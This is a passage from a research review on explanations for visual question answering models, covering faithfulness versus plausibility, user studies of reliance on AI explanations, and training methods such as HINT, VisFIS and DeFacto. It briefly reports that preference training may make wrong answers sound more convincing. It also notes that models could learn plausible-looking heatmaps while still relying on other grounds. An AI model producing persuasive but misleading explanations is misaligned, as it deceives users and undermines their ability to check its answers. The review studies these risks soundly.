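The label on the score made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy with the product was 67.5 percent when the researchers presented it as visual fidelity and 68.5 percent when they presented it as contrastiveness. The largest difference was for the contrastiveness score, where accuracy was 64.1 percent when they presented it under its own name and 69.1 percent when they presented it as a general confidence score, but groups of this size can differ that much by chance.

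Calibration seemed to matter more. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the answers scored 0.7 are right. The researchers showed four scores under the same label and found that calibration error explained about 60 percent of the variation in accuracy. This is suggestive at best, because with only four data points, unrelated quantities would correlate at least this strongly almost a quarter of the time.

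Some of the benefit may simply come from getting a second opinion from a better model. On a larger A-OKVQA sample, GPT-4o answered 91.0 percent of the questions correctly and LLaVA answered 69.6 percent. GPT-4o could also see the picture when it checked the details. He and colleagues didn't test whether showing people GPT-4o's own answer would have helped as much. They also didn't show anyone LLaVA's confidence in its answers, which was better calibrated than the product on A-OKVQA (an average error of 0.046 compared with 0.164) but much worse calibrated on a harder benchmark of college-level questions.

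The gain is not evidence that faithfulness helps users. Visual fidelity compares an explanation with the image, and contrastiveness compares it with the possible answers, so neither score depends on how LLaVA reached its answer. A low visual fidelity score can warn people about a hallucinated detail even when the model relied on that detail.

### Explanations that increase agreement with wrong answers

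In a supplementary study, He and colleagues showed people the answer first, then the explanation and finally the scores. On average across the seven A-OKVQA groups, the share of "unsure" replies fell from 71 to 24 percent when the explanation appeared, but accuracy among the replies that gave a judgment rose only from 59 to 60 percent.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured people's agreement with right and wrong answers separately. They gave 308 people text-only questions about obscure facts, each with two possible answers, along with replies from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether Theta gave an explanation and whether it linked to sources.

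| Theta's reply | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, but more with right ones, so accuracy rose from 44.5 to 47.7 percent. Accuracy was higher with sources, at 52.6 percent, because they also made people agree less with wrong answers. Sources had this effect even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

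Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7 percent of the wrong answers that had self-contradictory explanations and 83.3 percent of those that had consistent ones. Because only three questions had self-contradictory explanations, the difference may partly be due to the questions themselves.

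The closest evidence involving images comes from medical imaging. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues asked 85 doctors and medical students to each judge an AI's suggested findings on 80 chest X-rays. The suggestions were right 70 percent of the time. They came alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw a written explanation, a heatmap or both. But when the AI was wrong, people with only the written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Participants still liked the written explanations best. They also thought the AI was 17 percent less accurate when it gave heatmaps than when it gave written ones, although the same classifier made all the suggestions. Sieker and colleagues likewise found that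 explanations improved people's ratings of a VQA system that was giving wrong answers.

Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was, a measure that is similar to visual fidelity and, like it, differs from faithfulness. When correct statements supported a wrong suggestion, people with a written explanation were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than people without one. Combining text with a heatmap raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation when right suggestions came with mostly correct explanations and wrong ones with mostly incorrect explanations.

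Visual fidelity can help people spot wrong answers only if those answers tend to come with false details about the picture. In He and colleagues' larger A-OKVQA sample, the average visual fidelity score was 0.181 higher for LLaVA's right answers than for its wrong ones, but only 0.085 higher for GPT-4o's. If better models describe the picture correctly even when they answer wrongly, checking their descriptions will catch fewer of their mistakes.

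Wagner and Schlippe surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026). Eighty-eight percent of them considered it important that an AI explain its diagnosis, and half trusted false diagnoses across all the explanation methods tested. The explanations therefore did not reliably protect the physicians from trusting wrong diagnoses, but this result does not show that the explanations caused that trust.

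### Error verifiability

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call the property that these studies are after error verifiability: how well an explanation lets a reader determine whether an answer is correct. Their measure uses two judgments of each answer, one made without the explanation and one made with it. It sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the first judgment was correct. If *v*₁ to *v*₄ are the shares of correct second judgments in the four groups, then

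balanced verifiability = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄) / 4

If a model is right 90 percent of the time, someone who always believes it will also be right 90 percent of the time, without reading any explanations. On this measure, that person scores 1 in each of the two groups of right answers and 0 in each of the two groups of wrong ones, for an average of 0.5, the same as guessing.

In a test with 40 competition math problems, 19 students judged 83.6 percent of answers correctly without seeing the model's reasoning and 80.9 percent correctly when they saw it. Each setting had only 152 judgments, so the drop could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the reasoning helped.

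For larger comparisons, the researchers used language models as judges, on math and factual questions without images. Across seven models and five benchmarks, the most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest verifiability, mainly because the judges did worse on their wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences makes wrong answers sound more convincing. When they followed one model through its training, the judges' accuracy on the hardest-to-spot wrong answers to grade-school math questions fell from 0.717 to 0.602 after preference training. More persuasive writing may not explain the whole drop, because a model stops making obvious mistakes as it improves, and the remaining ones may be harder to spot however it explains them.

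Adding new information to the explanations helped, but simplifying them, dividing them into numbered steps, or expressing doubt where the model was least confident did not reliably help. For math, a model compared the explanation with several alternative solutions and rewrote it to point out disagreements, which raised verifiability by 0.024 to 0.083. This method did not work consistently for factual questions, but marking claims that a stronger model had flagged raised verifiability by 0.026 to 0.086. The product score in the VQA study also used outside information, from GPT-4o's check of the image.

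### When the user can't see the picture

He and colleagues had blind users in mind but did not recruit any. Their participants knew that the picture was hidden on purpose and could at least imagine what they were missing. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) reports that in real use, blind and low-vision people often blamed themselves for a system's unimportant mistakes, for instance by thinking they had pointed the camera badly. They could not tell whether the photograph or the system was at fault. They were more careful when the stakes were high, and one said they would not fully trust an AI about medicine.

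Someone who can't see an image can check a description of it by comparing it with others. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) tested this with 15 blind and low-vision people and nine difficult images. Participants got a single description, a list of nine from three VLMs, or a summary of where the nine agreed and disagreed. For a photograph of a room, the summary might show that one model described a bed and another an armchair.

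| What participants received | Unreliable claims reported per image | Perceived reliability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| Summary of differences | 2.62 | 3.93 |

Nine descriptions also contain more mistakes than one, so part of the increase came from having more to find. But people were also right more often when they reported a claim as false or speculative, 88 percent of the time with the summary compared with 78 percent with one description, so they had not just become suspicious of everything. With the summary, they nearly always gave disagreement as their reason, whereas with a single description they mostly complained about missing details. When the models all make the same mistake, this method won't reveal it.

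Telling users which details failed a check may work better than giving them a score. When He and colleagues replaced the visual fidelity score with sentences listing confirmed and unconfirmed details, users' accuracy rose from 62.9 to 68.6 percent on A-OKVQA and from 64.7 to 69.1 percent on VizWiz. But accuracy fell from 64.1 to 61.3 percent when they replaced the contrastiveness score with a list of other answers the explanation also supported.

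### Checkable or faithful

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation helps with a decision only insofar as it lets the person verify the answer. They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. They reviewed 29 experimental tasks in which people made decisions with AI advice, and looked for cases where the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. This happened in all five tasks where the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. It happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so the split supports their theory less strongly than a successful prediction would.

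Their main example is a maze. If an AI says that there is a way out and draws the path, a person can trace it in seconds, however the AI found it. A heatmap of the features that influenced the AI usually doesn't allow such a check. The AI may have used sensible features and still be wrong, or it may be right for a bad reason, so the person still has to solve the problem themselves. Even in the maze, the path can only confirm the AI's answer, because a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out.

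In VQA, a box around a street sign lets a sighted person check an answer about what the sign says. This saves little effort if the sign is in plain view, but highlighting saves more if the answer is in a long document. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) tested a system that highlights the evidence for its answers in documents. Participants reliably distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and often found the correct answer using only the highlighted evidence. They also said they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong, though they might not do so in practice. Whether an explanation can be checked also depends on the person using it. A blind user can't use the box to check an answer, and a junior doctor may not be able to judge a highlighted patch of lung.

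Sieker and colleagues instead conclude from misleading explanations that researchers should put faithfulness before plausibility. The best argument for their view is that checking one answer doesn't show how the model will fail on the next. When the network that names the main color of every picture gives the explanation "the petals are yellow", that explanation can pass every check and still give no warning of the next mistake. With faithful explanations, users who can't check every answer would know which ones to check.

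Fok and Weld accept part of this, saying that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI's abilities over time, find its faults or predict how it will handle new cases. To show how valuable such knowledge can be, they give the example of experienced photographers, who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to fail there. But photographers can learn this from spoiled pictures without any explanation, and in the prediction studies, people learned more from feedback on a model's answers than from heatmaps.

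The experiments on right and wrong answers were not designed to detect this long-term benefit. Kayser, Kim, He and their colleagues did not measure whether their explanations were faithful, and each participant judged at most 20 answers from what they believed was the same system.

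## Training models so that faithful explanations make sense to people

When a network answers "yellow" based only on the word "flower", a faithful explanation of the answer sounds absurd, and a better explanation method can't change that. Researchers can instead try to train the network to rely on what a person would rely on, so that a faithful explanation also sounds reasonable.

Training might make a model's explanations more plausible without changing how it reaches its answers. For example, a network might learn to produce heatmaps that highlight the right object while still basing its answers on something else, which would leave users worse off than an absurd heatmap would. Evidence for these methods therefore has to show that the model uses its input differently and that human guidance caused the change.

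### Teaching a network to doubt fragments

Feng and colleagues blamed the strange results of input reduction partly on training that never discourages confident answers to meaningless questions. To correct this, they ran input reduction on all the training questions and collected the shortest versions. They then retrained the network to answer the full questions correctly while being as uncertain as possible about the reduced ones. If x is a full question with its image, y the correct answer and x̃ a reduced question, the retraining maximizes

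Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

H is the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p* over all possible answers. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest (about 8.0 for 3,000 answers) when all answers are equally probable. The constant λ sets the weight of the second goal.

| VQA network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on full questions | 61.61% | 61.54% |
| Average length of reduced questions | 2.30 words | 2.87 words |
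| People's accuracy on reduced questions | 40.60% | 51.85% |
| People preferring reduced to random deletion | 61.60% | 61.88% |

The network lost almost no accuracy, and people's accuracy on its reduced questions rose by 11.25 percentage points. That closes a little under a third of the gap to the 76.11 percent that people scored on full questions. The gain is probably real, since it is about 2.3 standard errors if each of the 200 questions in each test counts as one independent judgment.

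It is less clear that the network now keeps better words. The reduced questions grew by about half a word on average, and longer ones are easier to answer whichever words they contain. Feng and colleagues controlled for this in the preference test by making new random versions that matched the new lengths. For VQA, people's preference for the reduced questions hardly changed. In reading comprehension it rose from 53.70 to 62.75 percent, which is better evidence that the choice of words improved there.

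The flower question now shrinks only to "What color is flower?", with the network's confidence in "yellow" at 0.745. People can understand that question, but they could also manage with "color flower". The search stopped because deleting the lowest-scoring remaining word changed the network's answer. The retrained network is therefore less likely to keep its answer when given only a fragment, but it may now depend on words that people don't need.

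In a control experiment, Feng and colleagues retrained networks to be uncertain about randomly shortened questions of the same lengths. This neither raised accuracy on full questions nor lengthened the reduced ones, so the networks apparently need training on the particular fragments they are wrongly confident about. For this control, however, they measured only the length of the reduced questions and did not test people on them.

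Nobody seems to have checked whether the retrained network processes *full* questions differently. Swapping the subject of a question for an unrelated noun, as Mudrakarta and colleagues did, would be a good test. If the network still answered "yellow" when asked about the color of the tweet, the retraining would have fixed little more than its response to fragments.

### Training on the regions that people use

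A more direct approach is to show the network where people look. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used records of people who had answered questions about blurred photographs by sharpening one part after another until they knew the answer. These records covered about 6 percent of the training data. The researchers used them to rank the regions of each image by importance to people, and used gradients to rank the same regions by importance to UpDn, the attention network from the tests with relevant and irrelevant objects. HINT, their method, penalizes every pair of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order from people:

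loss = Σ |α_r′ − α_r| over misordered pairs + λ × ordinary training loss

Here α is the gradient-based importance of a region for the correct answer. Applying the same penalty to attention weights didn't help, probably because later layers can ignore what the attention selects. The researchers also masked regions one at a time and recorded how the answer's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with gradients and 0.10 with attention, so training on gradients was more likely to change what the network used.

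VQA-CP is a rearranged dataset in which the common answers differ between training and testing, so a network that has only memorized common answers does badly. For example, the usual answer to "What sport…?" might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test. On this dataset, HINT raised UpDn's accuracy from 39.49 to 46.73 percent. When people compared heatmaps from two image-captioning networks, they preferred the one trained with HINT in 49.9 percent of responses and the ordinary one in 33.1 percent.

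Two other results fit poorly with the idea that the network had learned to look where people look. Accuracy rose by 22 points on yes/no questions but by only three on most other questions, and it fell slightly on counting questions. The rank correlation between the regions important to the network and those important to people rose only from 0.007 to 0.06, which is still close to zero.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested HINT by giving it the wrong regions. In one version they inverted the human scores, so the network learned to rely on the regions people had ignored. In two others they used random scores, fixed in one and redrawn on every pass through the data in the other.

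| What HINT trained on | VQA-CP test | Ordinary VQA validation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (UpDn alone) | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Regions people used | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| Regions people ignored | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| Fixed random regions | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| Changing random regions | 48.1% | 59.4% |

Networks trained on the wrong regions did as well on VQA-CP as those trained on the right ones. They also tended to get the same questions right, with an overlap of about 90 percent between the network trained on human regions and each of the others. A similar method by Wu and Mooney gave the same result.

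Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to forgetting. A network scores worse on VQA-CP if it has learned which answers are common, so anything that interferes with fitting the training data can help. HINT lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0 to 73.9 percent. To test their explanation, the researchers dropped the regions and added a loss that pushes the scores of all answers toward zero, including the correct one. With this loss applied to a fixed 1 percent of the data, accuracy reached 48.9 percent, slightly higher than HINT with human guidance.

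Networks trained on the human regions relied on relevant regions more often than networks trained on the other kinds of regions, and they lost less accuracy on the ordinary dataset. But the most influential region was among the three most relevant to people for only 29.76 percent of HINT's correct answers. If the gradients faithfully reflect which regions influenced the answers, most of HINT's correct answers would still have had an implausible explanation.

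### Four objectives and a random control

Ying and colleagues designed VisFIS with this failure in mind. They kept the ordinary training loss and added four objectives, each of which uses human annotations of the relevant objects:

| Objective | What training encourages |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The correct answer when the network sees only the relevant objects |
| Uncertainty | Equal probabilities for all answers when it sees only the irrelevant ones |
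| Invariance | Importance scores of zero for irrelevant objects |
| Alignment | Importance scores in the same proportions as people's |

The uncertainty objective applies the idea behind entropy retraining to objects instead of words, using human annotations to identify the uninformative ones. The first two objectives act on the network's answers, so the network can't satisfy them just by producing a better heatmap. Only the last two depend on importance scores, which again come from gradients.

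The researchers tested UpDn on questions with the same answer patterns as in training and on questions with unfamiliar patterns. CLEVR-XAI consists of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, so the relevant objects are known exactly. GQA-101k and VQA-HAT use photographs.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI, familiar | CLEVR-XAI, unfamiliar | GQA-101k, unfamiliar | VQA-HAT, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
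| Ordinary | 71.37% | 36.80% | 31.80% | 28.76% |
| HINT | 71.32% | 37.96% | 31.99% | 27.38% |
| VisFIS | 72.82% | 43.78% | 34.88% | 31.21% |
| VisFIS, random annotations | 69.70% | 33.28% | 29.93% | 27.51% |

VisFIS did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets when its annotations were random, so forgetting can't explain its gains. This control is harsher than the one for HINT, because random annotations often train the network to be uncertain when it sees exactly the object it needs. But VisFIS also beat a network that was trained to answer from random subsets of objects, without the misleading training about uncertainty. Its lead was 4.7 points on unfamiliar CLEVR-XAI questions. VisFIS also improved on familiar questions, where a network that merely forgets its training should get worse.

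Reich and colleagues' later test on GQA points the same way, since VisFIS raised UpDn's share of grounded answers much more than HINT did.

### Plausibility matters when the explanation is faithful

Ying and colleagues then asked whether networks are right more often when their explanations resemble people's. For 4 million predictions by UpDn networks on CLEVR-XAI, they measured each explanation's plausibility as its rank correlation with the human annotation. They also sorted the explanations into three groups by faithfulness, measured by sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and fitted a curve to each group.

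In the most faithful group, the network answered correctly about 90 percent of the time when the explanation was as plausible as possible, but about 12.5 percent of the time when it was as implausible as possible. In the least faithful group, plausibility was essentially unrelated to accuracy. This makes sense if a faithful explanation highlights the wrong object only when the network used the wrong object. An unfaithful explanation can highlight the right object by luck, regardless of what the network used.

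This is the best argument in the VQA literature for wanting explanations to be both faithful and plausible. If a heatmap is faithful, its plausibility gives the user some evidence about whether the answer is right. But the researchers acknowledge that the finding is a correlation. An easy question about one conspicuous object may tend to produce both a right answer and a plausible explanation, without either causing the other. The 90 and 12.5 percent figures are also the two ends of a fitted curve, and they describe computer-generated scenes.

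The training objectives did not always make a network's explanations more plausible on average. In a comparison of the objectives on CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS produced the most accurate network, but its average plausibility was 22.67, compared with 28.82 for ordinary training (the scores are rank correlations multiplied by 100). The alignment objective alone raised plausibility to 37.20, with an accuracy of 41.61 percent on unfamiliar questions. The uncertainty objective alone lowered plausibility to 8.56.

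Ying and colleagues suggest that VisFIS works by making faithful explanations more plausible. If so, the average plausibility of all explanations could still fall, since it includes unfaithful ones. Confirming their suggestion would require comparing the average plausibility of faithful explanations before and after training.

The network's behavior did become more sensible in one respect. Given only the relevant objects, it answered 76.65 percent of questions correctly after VisFIS training, compared with 48.82 percent after ordinary training. However, measures of this kind didn't help predict which networks would do well on unfamiliar questions. Accuracy on familiar questions alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on unfamiliar ones, and adding the measures gave a correlation of 0.852.

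### Rewarding heatmaps and attention in vision-language models

Most recent methods use reinforcement learning. A VLM writes several responses to the same question, a formula gives each a reward, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on what the formula rewards. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), for example, "visual faithfulness" means that statements are true of the image, which is visual fidelity rather than faithfulness to the model.

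The closest successor to HINT comes from Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*. They compute a heatmap that traces how the image influences the answer by way of the model's written reasoning. Part of the reward is the share of the heatmap that falls inside a box around the relevant region:

reward = heatmap total inside the box / heatmap total over the whole image

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this share rose from 19.26 to 30.08 percent on test questions. A version trained without the heatmap reward reached 25.32 percent, so more than half of the increase came from the rest of the training. The heatmap reward also raised average accuracy across nine benchmarks by 1.5 percent.

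Gong and colleagues describe the larger share as better interpretability, but a match with annotated boxes measures plausibility. In their deletion tests, the heatmap method matched or beat older methods, but they ran those tests on an off-the-shelf model. Training that rewards a heatmap could make it less faithful. The method counts only each image patch's direct contribution to a word, so the model might learn to move its direct contributions into the box while indirect ones still come from elsewhere.

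One of their results also resembles the problem with HINT. A model rewarded only for its heatmaps, and not for correct answers, was just 0.6 percent less accurate than the full version. The researchers think this is because looking in the right place usually leads to the right answer. The obvious way to check is to use random boxes, but none of the variants they compare does this.

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) uses masking to identify where in a response the model should attend to the image. It first trains the model to attend to the relevant image regions before it starts reasoning. Then, for each response, it hides those regions and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change at each point in the text. Correct answers earn an extra reward if the model attends to the image at least about twice as much at the points with the largest changes as it does elsewhere in the response.

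Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 51.3 percent, compared with 47.9 percent when training rewarded only correct answers. The extra attention reward accounted for 2.1 points of the gain. "Faithful use", the share of correctly stated visual facts that the model then used consistently in its reasoning, rose from 63.3 to 66.7 percent, as judged by Gemini 3 Flash.

They conclude that faithful use influences accuracy more directly than correct perception does, but their comparison gives this mixed support. Another training method, VPPO, raised accuracy on the same problems from 26.5 to 41.9 percent, while faithful use fell from 63.3 to 62.9 percent. Faithful use also describes only the written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

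### Rewarding the right response to missing evidence

Rewards can also depend on how removing evidence affects the model. *Evidence-RL* (2026) removes image regions proposed by an object detector and includes the resulting loss of support for the answer in the reward, so it needs no annotations for individual questions.

*DeFacto* (Xu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) trains a VLM on three versions of each picture. When the picture is complete, the model has to mark the relevant regions and answer correctly. When a mask covers those regions, it has to answer "unknown". When masks cover only irrelevant regions, it has to answer correctly again, which stops it from learning to say "unknown" whenever it sees a mask. The model is penalized for guessing without the evidence, and penalized more if the guess is correct.

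These are close relatives of the VisFIS objectives, and they turn comprehensiveness and sufficiency into lessons. They also make masked pictures a normal part of training, so a later masking test no longer uses unfamiliar input. The researchers tested the model on 1,500 questions for which people had marked the evidence:

| | DeepEyes | GRIT | DeFacto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "unknown" when the evidence is masked | 33.1% | 46.1% | 64.1% |
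| Says "unknown" when the picture is replaced | 40.3% | 46.3% | 61.4% |
| Right answer, wrong region marked | 11.0% | 11.6% | 5.6% |

The other two models also mark or zoom in on regions as they reason, but they weren't trained to say "unknown" in this way, so the comparison favors DeFacto. DeFacto still gave an answer in more than a third of the cases where the evidence was gone. The result is still better evidence than a heatmap score, because the reward and the test both concern the answer. Accuracy also rose, from 52.5 percent for the original Qwen2.5-VL to 60.8 percent.

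*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar experiment to compare how much differently trained models depend on the evidence. The researchers took 150 chart questions that every model had answered correctly and hid the part of each chart needed to answer the question. Confidence in the correct answer fell by 15.64 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 44.23 points with the researchers' own method, which guides the model's attention to the image. The altered charts were the same for all the models, so the way the researchers hid the evidence can't easily explain the difference.

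### Better evidence that the answer barely needs

Some VLMs zoom in on parts of a picture as they reason, and the crops appear to show what the answer is based on. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing the crops with ones from the wrong part of the picture. In a separate test, they inserted mistakes into the written reasoning. They also checked whether GPT-4o could answer the question from the original crops alone.

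They then trained a model of their own. It earned extra reward when another VLM could answer correctly from its crops, and more if the crops were small. Without the second condition, the model learned to select huge crops, sometimes the entire picture. These are the results on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs:

| Model | Crops sufficient for the right answer | Accuracy lost with wrong crops | Accuracy lost with mistakes in the text |
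|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 40.98% | 1.64 points | 8.20 points |
| DeepEyes | 59.41% | 1.05 points | 13.09 points |
| Liu and colleagues' model | 75.92% | 3.66 points | 17.80 points |

The training made the crops much better evidence, so a person looking at them would more often see why the answer is right. But the model's own answers still depended very little on the crops. Mistakes in the text reduced accuracy about five times as much as wrong crops did, the same ratio as for Pixel-Reasoner, the main comparison model. This is because the reward checks whether another model can answer from the crops, not whether this model did.

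A small loss doesn't prove that the model didn't use its crops, since it still has the full picture and may recover from a bad crop. *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026) reports that its 4-billion-parameter model scored 93.2 percent on V\* with regions it had chosen itself and 93.7 percent with annotated ones. Random regions reduced its performance much less than that of the model it started from, which the researchers describe as robustness. By Liu and colleagues' standard, the same result would suggest that training had made the answers depend less on the regions. The right interpretation depends on whether the model detected that the regions were useless or never used them much.

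A model may depend heavily on a piece of evidence but use it to support the wrong answer. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) gives the example of a picture of a boy with a blue umbrella and a woman with a red one. A close-up of the woman's umbrella should make "red" more probable if the question is about her umbrella, but not if it is about the boy's. A removal test would show only that the close-up had some effect on the answer.

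The researchers therefore change the question and its evidence together, and check whether the effect moves to the new answer:

transfer = rise in the new answer's probability / rise in the original answer's probability

They cap the ratio at 1, count a fall as zero, and average over questions where the original evidence helped. Their system, RIVET, leaves the VLM unchanged and trains a separate module to combine the evidence with the VLM's answer probabilities. Because the module tracks which object each observation belongs to, it should be able to tell the two umbrellas apart. Average transfer was 0.651, compared with 0.512 for a module of the same size and training that combined evidence in a simpler way. With either module, a good part of the effect did not transfer to the answer the evidence supported.

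## Whether an explanation must lose accuracy to be understood

Researchers who can't retrain a model have to explain it as it is, and many believe that they must then choose between accuracy and clarity. Reich and colleagues, for example, write that faithful explanations reflect a model more accurately, "possibly at the expense of human interpretability". Papers rarely spell out why this should be so, but the argument seems to be:

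1. Models sometimes answer on grounds that no person would accept.
2. A faithful explanation reports those grounds.
3. People understand only grounds that they would accept.
4. So people sometimes can't understand faithful explanations.

### How often models and people rely on the same things

Models do answer on unacceptable grounds. The network that Mudrakarta and colleagues tested usually kept its answer when they replaced the subject of the question with an unrelated noun such as "tweet". But how often a model's grounds differ from a person's depends on the task.

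Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, recorded where people looked while naming objects in photographs or searching driving scenes for vehicles. They then treated these records as heatmaps of a network doing the same task, and tested their faithfulness by deleting and inserting the marked regions. The human maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM for networks that name objects. They were mostly more faithful than the existing heatmap methods for networks that locate objects, although the participants knew nothing about the networks.

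The researchers also tuned the only eight parameters of a heatmap method to make its maps resemble the human ones as closely as possible. The maps became more plausible for both tasks. They became slightly less faithful in most cases for the networks that name objects, but more faithful on most measures for the networks that locate them.

If a network uses roughly the same information as people, an explanation can be both faithful and plausible. But the result for locating objects may also reflect a poor starting point, since Grad-CAM was not designed to mark individual objects, and a method that does badly on both properties can improve on both. There is a trade-off only if the best available explanations can't become more faithful without becoming less plausible, or vice versa.

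### What a faithful explanation can leave out

A faithful explanation may not have to report the bad grounds. "The answer came from the yellow petals" is true of the network that names the main color of any picture, but it is acceptable only because it omits that the network ignored most of the question. Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (XAI means explainable AI), note that even highly faithful explanations can differ, so there is some room to choose among them.

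Someone given the acceptable explanation would know only about the petals, and so would not foresee the model answering "green" for a small yellow flower in a green meadow. The premise therefore holds for explanations complete enough to predict such mistakes, and people need those explanations if they want to know when a model will fail.

Faithfulness alone doesn't make an explanation useful. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that a tautology can be perfectly faithful without providing any information. An example would be "The network answered 'yellow' because 'yellow' got the highest score."

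If an explanation cites strange reasons for an answer, the model may not have used them. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes that the explanation method may be at fault.

### Understanding a bad reason

The argument wrongly assumes that people understand only reasons they would accept. People can understand the explanation that a network "read only the word 'flower' and named the main color," even though that is a poor reason for an answer. A teacher who finds out that a pupil copied an answer from a neighbor understands where the answer came from without thinking that copying was a good way to get it.

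Jin and colleagues make the same objection with a network that distinguishes bees from flies. Suppose it answers "bee" and the heatmap highlights a flower. A viewer may not see what the highlighted area has to do with bees. If a text label names the highlighted features, the viewer can see that the network treats flowers as a sign of a bee. The explanation is then much easier to understand, though still implausible. Jin and colleagues conclude that plausible features are sufficient for understanding but not necessary. They did not test this constructed example on people, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all explanations.

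Even "sufficient" may be too strong a word. If the heatmap had highlighted the bee, a viewer would have understood why "bee" is the right answer, but might not have learned whether the network used the bee's wings, its stripes or the sky around it.

The opposite view is easiest to find in work on language models. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue that the two properties diverge because training on human text and then on human ratings rewards answers that sound right. They suspect that making explanations more plausible may make them less faithful, but they don't measure this. They say the purpose of an explanation determines which property matters more, since a doctor needs a faithful explanation of a diagnosis while a student needs a plausible one.

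Agarwal and colleagues' example of a student who asks for the value of 5! shows how easily implausible explanations are confused with unintelligible ones. The model may have simply memorized the answer. Agarwal and colleagues say that faithful explanations may be too complex or detailed for users, and that 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 would serve the student better. But "the model had memorized it" is simple and easy to understand, even though it doesn't teach anyone about factorials. The student wants a lesson in mathematics, not an explanation of the model, so the multiplication can be the better reply without being a more understandable account of what the model did.

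Their medical example supports the objection more clearly. A model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy, and its explanation lists blood counts and hormone levels, but the prediction is based on the number of days since the last appointment. A faithful explanation would make no medical sense, but any doctor would understand it and know not to trust the prediction.

Definitions add to the confusion. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) calls explanations plausible if a user can reason about them, which is closer to what this report calls intelligible. Ratings of plausibility and intelligibility can differ when researchers ask about them separately. In *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024), ten annotators found one method's explanations the most convincing but slightly harder to understand than those of other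 methods, probably because of their length.

### Grounds that people have no words for

A faithful explanation can be unintelligible even when the network's grounds are sensible. "Filter 2 has a high activation" might describe a sensible way of recognizing a bird, but most people can't understand it because they don't know what filter 2 responds to. If it responds to red eyes, translating the explanation into those terms makes it understandable without making it less accurate. If it responds to a pattern of scattered pixels that no person can see, there may be nothing to translate it into. Saying that the network relied on a pattern invisible to people would still be true and useful as a warning, but it wouldn't help anyone predict the next answer.

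How much an explanation needs rewording depends on who will read it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, observe that the most faithful explanations are often the hardest for people without technical training to understand. They suggest using language models to rewrite these explanations in terms and detail that suit each audience. They also warn that a language model may omit things, read too much into the data or invent causes, so someone or something has to check the result. An explanation fitted to its audience should still be faithful, even if it isn't what they expect to hear, and Herrewijnen and colleagues insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

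*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) goes further and describes a move from explanations that strictly match the algorithm toward ones that are plausible in context. An expert quoted in the paper objects that users would no longer know where the information came from. This objection seems right if the added context appears to be part of what the model did. A doctor might well want background on a disease alongside a diagnosis, but needs to know which sentences describe the model.

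### Reading explanations as reasons

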